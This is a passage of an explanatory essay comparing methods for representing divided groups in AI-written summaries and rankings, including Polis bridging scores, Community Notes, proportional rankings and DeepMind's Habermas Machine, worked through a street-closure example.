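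In one example from Remesh, the question was whether pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethical or political factors. About 80% of the simulated people agreed, so the dissenters fell short of the 25% quota for one of the slate's four places. K-means and random choice each included dissenters anyway, and both failed the test because the majority then had too few places. A reader who wanted to know the arguments on both sides might well have preferred the slates that failed.

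A more basic limitation is that the chosen answers are representative only of simulated people, and no human rated whether the answers represented their own views. If the simulations overstate common opinions, as models trained on popular text may do, even a perfect router would overrepresent those opinions. Kraiczy and colleagues also leave open how a model should combine the chosen answers, and a slate with one answer from C's side is of little use if the final text drops it.

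### A fixed set of communities

An older system, *Modular Pluralism* (2024), uses the same six small language models to comment on every question. They were trained on news and social media text from the American left, centre and right, with one model for each combination of source and leaning. A larger model then uses their comments in one of three ways. For Overton pluralism, it summarises all six. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment closest to the perspective the user named. For distributional pluralism, it produces answer probabilities from each comment and averages them, weighted by community size.

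On average, the Overton version's answers covered a 68.5% larger share of the relevant values. Human judges also found them more pluralistic than answers from models simply told to include diverse views. Developers can add another small model for a missing community, but only if they notice that it is missing. Six models based on national politics will have little information about a delivery driver's objections to closing one street. The Overton version also gives each community one comment regardless of its size, so it aims for coverage rather than proportionality.

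It also treats everyone in a community as alike. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead build groups for each question from traits such as age, education and religion, and generate several perspectives within each group. They compared the predicted answers with real surveys from 131 countries, a better test than comparing them with simulations. Their method reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) from the survey results by 8.4 to 26.4% relative to Modular Pluralism, depending on the model and question set.

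Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better overall than weighting groups by size, even though the aim was to match the population. The difference was at most 0.008, on distances of about 0.24 to 0.33. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, so weighting by size gave more influence to less accurate predictions. Their estimates of group size are also rough because they assume that traits such as religion and education are unrelated. A proportional slate built from simulated people could have the same problem.

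### Ranking a whole thread

A visitor to a website may read three comments or thirty, so the comments need an order that works wherever the visitor stops. Skowron, Lackner and colleagues (2016) propose in *Proportional Rankings* that every initial part of a ranking should represent groups in proportion to their size. They suggest using such rankings in recommender systems and for lists of competing proposals.

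One version of Thiele's method produces such a list by adding one comment at a time. Each person's vote counts for 1/(1 + the number of comments they approve that are already on the list). If everyone approves only their own side's comments, successive comments for A are worth 60, 30, 20, 15 and so on, those for B are worth 25, 12.5 and 8.3, and those for C are worth 15 and 7.5. The list begins A, A, B, A, and C's first comment comes fifth or sixth, rather than 111th as it does when the votes are added up. The first ten comments include seven for A, two for B and one for C.

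The step-by-step version can fail JR when people approve comments from several sides. Sánchez-Fernández and Elkind prove that this can happen with slates of six or more, but never with slates of three, four or five. It is also not always possible for a ranking to be proportional at every length. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) describes a case in which four voters have different favourites but the same second choice. A list of four should include all four favourites, which leaves no room for the shared second choice. But then two of the voters have neither of their top two choices in the first two places, although they make up half the electorate and agree on a candidate who would satisfy both. The paper proves that some ranking always meets a related condition, which tests the first r entries using only each person's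 top r choices. The example shows that such a ranking may have to give up proportionality at another length.

A site could also stop trying to serve everyone with one list. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, ask how to replace a large number of rankings with a few that represent them. Their main use for this is in preference training, where a developer might want several reward models instead of one average. A discussion site could use the same method to offer readers a choice of several orders. Halpern and colleagues define three kinds of proportionality for k output rankings, where t is any whole number up to k:

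- If at least tn/k people put a comment in their top ℓ, at least t of the output rankings must do so too.
- If at least tn/k people prefer one comment to another, at least t of the output rankings must agree.
- If at least tn/k people have the same set of comments at the top, in any order, at least t of the output rankings must also have that set at the top.

The first and third are always possible, and a computer can find suitable rankings quickly. The second can be impossible, because majorities on different pairs of comments may not fit together into a few consistent orders. The second is always possible if the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The street dispute roughly fits this pattern, with full closure at one end, exemptions in the middle and an open street at the other. A resident who prefers both full closure and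 an open street to exemptions would not fit it.

All these methods require a record of which comments each person approves, which public vote totals don't provide. If a comment for A and a comment for C each have 40 upvotes, the voters could be the same 40 people or 80 different ones. The site hosting the discussion has these records, but a language model that reads a copy of the page has only the totals. It would have to infer each person's approvals from their comments, as Fish and colleagues' process does, and it would have no information about people who voted without commenting.

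## Writing one statement for a divided group

A slate can give several groups a statement each, but some settings have room for only one. A town council may want a single paragraph at the top of its consultation report, and a social network may show only one correction under a misleading post. A minority can't claim a share of the places when there is only one, so its protection depends on how people or software write and choose the text.

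### Polis and group-informed consensus

Polis, the discussion tool whose software OvertonBench adapted, gives each statement a bridging score, which rewards support across opposed groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines the score as the product, over all groups g, of

(agreements in g + 1) / (votes in g + 2).

Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group agrees. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in the group has voted.

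Suppose a group of 60 and a group of 40 vote on two statements, everyone votes, and each statement gets 58 agreements. The statement with 54 agreements from the first group and 4 from the second scores (55/62) × (5/42), or about 0.11. The statement with 36 from the first group and 22 from the second scores (37/62) × (23/42), or about 0.33.

In the street thread, suppose the software puts the supporters of A (close the street), B (close it with exemptions) and C (leave it open) into three separate groups, and they vote like this:

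| Statement | A (60) | B (25) | C (15) | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street to all cars | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0.002 |
| Close it with exemptions | 40 | 25 | 3 | 68 | 0.15 |
| Leave it open | 0 | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0.002 |
| Let the whole town vote | 30 | 15 | 9 | 54 | 0.17 |
| The main street should be safe and welcoming | 57 | 24 | 14 | 95 | 0.76 |

C's supporters can lower the rank of a statement they dislike, so the exemptions rank below the town vote despite having 14 more supporters. But they can't get their own view ranked highly, and "Leave it open" scores as badly as full closure. Hardly anyone would dispute the top-ranked statement, but it doesn't help the council.

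The veto is also weaker for very small groups. Fifteen people who all vote against a statement multiply its score by 1/17, while a group of two who both vote against it multiply it by 1/4.

The Computational Democracy Project warns that scores can vary a lot with how the software divides people into groups. If the software merged B's and C's supporters into one group of 40, the exemptions would score 0.46 and the town vote 0.30, so C's supporters would lose their veto even though no one had changed their vote.

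Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, object to relying on one fixed grouping. They also show that Polis, by multiplying approval rates, favours equal numbers of supporters from each group, which gives the smaller group extra influence. For example, ignoring the added 1 and 2, a statement with 60 supporters across groups of 70 and 30 scores 0.36 if 60% of each group approves. It scores 0.43 if 30 people from each group approve, which is all of the smaller group but only 43% of the larger one. Remesh favours equal rates because it uses the lowest approval rate in any group.

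One of their alternatives treats every comment y as a possible dividing line. The score of a statement x is the average, over all comments y, of

4 × (share of people who approve x and y) × (share who approve x but not y).

This is proportional to the total disagreement between pairs of people who approve x, where two people's disagreement is the share of comments on which their votes differ. Blair and colleagues found that their scores were much more robust than Polis's when many votes were missing.

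However, the average gives every comment equal weight, so people who write more comments have more influence over which divisions matter. C's supporters wrote 90 of the thread's 200 comments. If everyone approves only their own side's comments, the division between C and everyone else gets 45% of the weight.

### Community Notes

X uses bridging to decide which corrections to show under posts. Volunteers write the corrections, called Community Notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Instead of sorting raters into groups, the software uses matrix factorisation, which infers the main line of disagreement from the table of ratings. The core model in X's public documentation predicts the rating that person u gives note n as

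μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

Here μ is a general average, i_u is how generous the rater is, f_u is the rater's place on the main line of disagreement, and f_n is the note's lean along that line. The last term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after the model has allowed for its lean. The software chooses the values that best fit the ratings, but it penalizes large values, more heavily for i than for f, so it tends to explain praise by shared leanings first. Under the basic rule, a note appears once i_n reaches 0.40, though X has added further checks.

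Suppose μ is 0.2, the penalty is zero, and raters are of average generosity and fall into two camps with f = 1 and f = −1. One note gets "helpful" from 95% of the first camp and 5% of the second, and 90 of its 100 raters belong to the first camp. Overall, 86% of its raters like it, but the model attributes 0.45 to lean and leaves i_n at 0.3, so the note stays hidden. Another note gets "helpful" from 70% of each camp, so its i_n is 0.5 and it appears. In effect, i_n reflects how someone halfway between the camps would rate the note.

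This protects the smaller side of the main divide, but it does little for a minority that the divide doesn't separate from everyone else. A note about disabled parking that appeals to both left and right can appear even if most of the disabled drivers who rate it think it is wrong. Polis might put those drivers in their own group, with a veto.

The requirement for broad support also keeps useful notes hidden. In October 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about US elections for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. It found that X was not showing the notes to all users on 209 of them (74%). The group chose the posts and judged the notes itself, so the figure may not apply to other subjects. The share of all proposed notes that stay hidden would be a poor measure of how often useful notes are hidden, because many proposed notes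 are wrong or unnecessary.

Other notes are slow to appear, according to an analysis among the public comments published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The analysis credits public criticism of this delay with prompting X to announce a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025.

Organised raters may also be able to remove a note. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a note that refuted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned "helpful" status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its Telegram subscribers, who numbered more than 160,000, to rate the note unhelpful. The note lost its status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign was responsible, but the Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals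 by that channel and one other. Organised groups can try to block accurate notes using the same rule that lets a genuine minority block one-sided ones.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis and Community Notes can only promote texts that somebody has already written. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five. Each question took about 15 minutes:

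1. Each member privately wrote an opinion, averaging 65 words.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model, the personalised reward model, predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predictions.
3. The members ranked a set of statements from the machine themselves, and the same voting rule picked a winner.
4. Each member privately criticised the winner. The machine used these critiques, along with the opinions and the first winner, to write revised statements.
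5. The members ranked the revised statements and then chose between the first winner and the new one.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the Schulze method as an example of a voting rule. Like a maximal lottery, it works from head-to-head majorities, so near-copies of a statement can't change which of the other statements wins. But if three of the five members have the same favourite, that statement wins however much the other two dislike it. The minority's protection therefore has to come from the drafts and the critiques. The machine had no special method for varying its drafts, apart from avoiding exact duplicates.

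To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and paid one member of each to act as mediator, offering a large bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the human mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers accounted for length. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals.

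A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than those of human mediators. They found no clear difference in whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly. The machine's advantage therefore seems to lie mostly in better writing.

The critiques helped. In the three main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first winner 64 to 68% of the time. Revised statements also did better than new ones written without the critiques, so people weren't just favouring whatever they read last.

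Groups also became less divided. The gap between the share of members who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed grew by about eight percentage points, but didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. A representative sample of 200 UK residents, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, showed a similar increase in agreement. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

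### Did the results favour the majority?

Sharoff reports in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) that opinions in these experiments were more likely to move towards the majority. The original figures support this. In the three main experiments, the majority grew in 29 to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26%.

The statements themselves moved the other way. To measure this, Tessler and colleagues turned each opinion and statement into a list of numbers and calculated its place on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then found the weight w for which

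statement = w × minority average + (1 − w) × majority average.

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, equal to their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques gave them more than proportional influence on the text.

These findings are compatible. If the majority's average opinion is +1 and the minority's is −1, a minority weight of 0.29 places the statement at +0.42, and a weight of 0.36 places it at +0.28, still on the majority's side. If everyone moves some way towards the statement, some minority members will cross the middle, while most majority members have no reason to. The majority can therefore grow even when the statement gives the minority extra weight. The researchers found no significant relationship between how many of a group's statements leaned towards the majority and how far the group moved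 that way.

The weight of 0.36 is weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds. A text's place on the line explained only 41% of the variation in the positions people reported. The measure also captures which side a text leans towards but not the reasons it gives. A vague statement that avoids taking sides would probably fall near the middle of the line, and the formula would give the minority a weight of almost a half. Some of the increase after the critiques could come from vaguer statements.

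In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that a machine seeking endorsement from a large group might write short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in two more stages. People could check each stage, but a small minority could lose its view early. If 15% of the residents want to leave the street open and the seating is random, each table has only about a 1 in 700 chance of having a majority who agree with them. Their view would have to be included in the statements of tables where they lack a majority, and then survive two more rounds of merging.

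The predicted rankings may also be less accurate for some people than for others. Tessler and colleagues mention people who struggle to express their views or who usually write in non-standard English. Because the predictions are in effect used as votes, an inaccurate one means that someone's preferences are counted wrongly.

### Choosing each word collectively

The Habermas Machine holds its vote after a model has written the drafts, so the group can choose only from what the model wrote. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, use the group's preferences while the statement is being written. Their method treats a statement as a path through a tree, where each branch adds one token. For each person, a language model given their opinion assigns a probability to every possible next token. The product of the probabilities along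 a path is the statement's value to that person, so a statement has a higher value for someone if it reads like something they might have written.

Blair and Larson offer two ways to use these values. One looks for a fair lottery over the possible statements. Write U_i(p) for the average value of lottery p to person i. The lottery is in the core if there is no group S, out of n people, and no other lottery p′ for which

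(|S|/n) × U_i(p′) ≥ U_i(p) for everyone in S,

with a strict improvement for at least one of them. A group with 15% of the people can therefore claim 15% of the probability, and the lottery must serve its members at least as well as they could serve themselves with that share. Maximising the sum of log U_i(p) over all the people always produces a lottery in the core.

The other way produces a single statement and maximises the satisfaction of whoever is worst off:

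max over statements X of min over people i of Σ log π_i(next token).

Here π_i is the probability from person i's model, and the sum runs over the tokens in X.

The two aims can lead to very different results. Suppose each side in the street thread values its own statement at 1 and the other sides' statements at 0, and everyone values "Let the whole town vote" at v.

| Value of the town vote (v) | Lottery in the core | Best statement for the worst-off |
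|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | A 60%, B 25%, C 15% | Town vote |
| 0.3 | A 60%, B 25%, C 15% | Town vote |
| 0.5 | Town vote 80%, A 20% | Town vote |
| 0.6 or more | Town vote 100% | Town vote |

The lottery settles on the compromise only if people like it enough. The worst-off rule picks it even if everyone values it only slightly, because every other statement is worth nothing to somebody. The worst-off rule also ignores how many people hold each view, so it would make the same choice if C had one supporter instead of fifteen. This strongly protects a tiny minority from a statement it hates, but the resulting text may have little substance.

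The lottery is awkward for a council that publishes one report. The draw is fair in advance, but readers see only the result, and when v is low, there is a 15% chance that the "consensus" will simply be C's position.

Blair and Larson prove fairness only for the lottery, and only among the statements in the tree. They have no guarantee for the single statement. They tested the lottery on a toy tree with three choices at each of four steps, which makes 81 statements. A tree for a real paragraph of 100 tokens, with just two choices at each step, would contain more than 10^30. Grouping tokens into larger blocks shrinks the tree, but they prove that this can remove the best compromises, with no limit on how much worse the result may be.

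To find a single statement, their search keeps the four most promising beginnings at each step. They tested it on three discussions from the Habermas Machine's data and measured how unlikely each statement was under the model of the worst-off person, so lower scores are better. The search scored 2.87, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four ordinary drafts, 9.67 for a prompt-based version of the Habermas Machine and 15.69 for the original machine's statements.

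This comparison favours the search, because it was designed to reduce surprise. The same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote and scored the statements for every method except the original machine, which used a different model. Predictable phrases also tend to score well with everyone, regardless of their content. No participants rated the new statements. In a separate check on 42 people's views about abortion, the model's probabilities helped predict which statements people agreed with, but Blair and Larson call the correlation "still somewhat low".

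### Simulated legislators

Another way to check whether one text represents a divided group is to compare it with a text that the group published. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, does this for six Swiss political parties. He built simulated versions of 138 members of parliament from their votes, speeches and party documents between 2003 and 2023, then asked them about 12 proposals that later went to a popular vote.

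Each simulated legislator wrote a position consistent with the real legislator's recorded vote. A language model acting as mediator drafted four statements for the party, each at most 200 tokens long. Every legislator in the party commented on what each draft got right, left out or distorted, and gave a verdict that software converted into a rating from 1 to 5. The draft with the highest average rating advanced to the next round, and the mediator used the comments to write four new ones. This continued for five rounds.

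Gudiño-Rosero then measured coverage much as OvertonBench does, using a cut-off of 3.75 and grouping the legislators into factions by their voting records. The table shows how often the statements clearly covered more factions than the party's press release on the same proposal. The last column gives the correlation between the simulated legislators' ratings of press releases and ratings based on what the real legislators said in parliament.

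| Party | Clear improvement | Correlation with speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 0.54 |
| FDP (Liberals) | 9 of 10 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | – |

The statements did better in 47 of 62 comparisons, even though they were short and the press releases had no length limit. But the mediator had five chances to revise them for the same legislators who then judged them, while nobody revised the press releases for that audience. Press releases also serve a different purpose, which may include persuading voters and making the party look united. The Centre's result is especially uncertain because its simulated legislators predicted the real ones' speeches poorly. When Gudiño-Rosero used ratings based on speeches instead, the statements still usually did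 better for most parties, but the Liberals' result fell to 3 of 7.

The Centre's statement on a proposed climate fund shows that high coverage can conceal division within a group. It calls climate protection and social justice important goals, then opposes the fund because of its cost and the risk of centralisation. Members who care most about the climate might feel acknowledged, but a voter couldn't tell from the statement how many of the party's legislators, if any, supported the fund.

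### Common ground and hidden disagreement

Gudiño-Rosero accepts this criticism, noting that a statement can absorb a minority's concerns into one collective voice and hide disputes that voters need to know about. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* criticizes the Habermas Machine more broadly, arguing that its design overvalues agreement, confines participation to a private exchange and leaves people with little to do except supply and rate opinions. *Computing Consensus* (2026) similarly examines Polis and argues that technologists who promise to save democracy also promote a particular idea of what democracy is.

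Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view. People may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement", which gives them a shared basis for later decisions. Their data offer some support. In two thirds of discussions, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. But that figure combines majority and minority members, and people in the majority had less reason to object.

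In the first main experiment, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, so about six in ten groups were still not unanimous at the end. A statement that reported only their common ground would misrepresent them. The machine chooses statements by predicted approval, so it will include the remaining disagreement only if members prefer statements that do.

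The objection therefore applies to texts that present only the agreement, but not to every attempt to write one text. A council could publish the common ground together with the dissents, as courts do when judges disagree. For the street, it might write: "Sixty of the 100 participants want to close the street to all cars, mainly for safety. Twenty-five would exempt disabled drivers and deliveries. Fifteen want to leave it open, partly because drivers need to reach the shops. Just over half would accept a town vote." This takes fewer than 50 words and gives each view, how many people hold it and a possible way forward.

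Gudiño-Rosero proposes a similar format for parties, with an explicit recommendation followed by the points on which their representatives disagree, but has not tested whether coverage would stay as high. Ratings could fall, because people may score a text lower if it spends several sentences on views they reject. That would be a reason to stop choosing texts by average approval rather than to leave the dissents out.

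Publishing dissents doesn't resolve the complaint about participation. Members of a Habermas Machine group never talk to one another, and in their 2026 paper Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that such a process may not build the trust and empathy that people can gain from meeting in person. The council must also decide how large a group must be to have its own dissent. One way is to use the rules for proportional slates, which can set a minimum size and divide the available words between groups. The dissenters should also approve the wording of their dissent, because a model that has learned mostly from popular arguments may write a weak version of an unpopular one.
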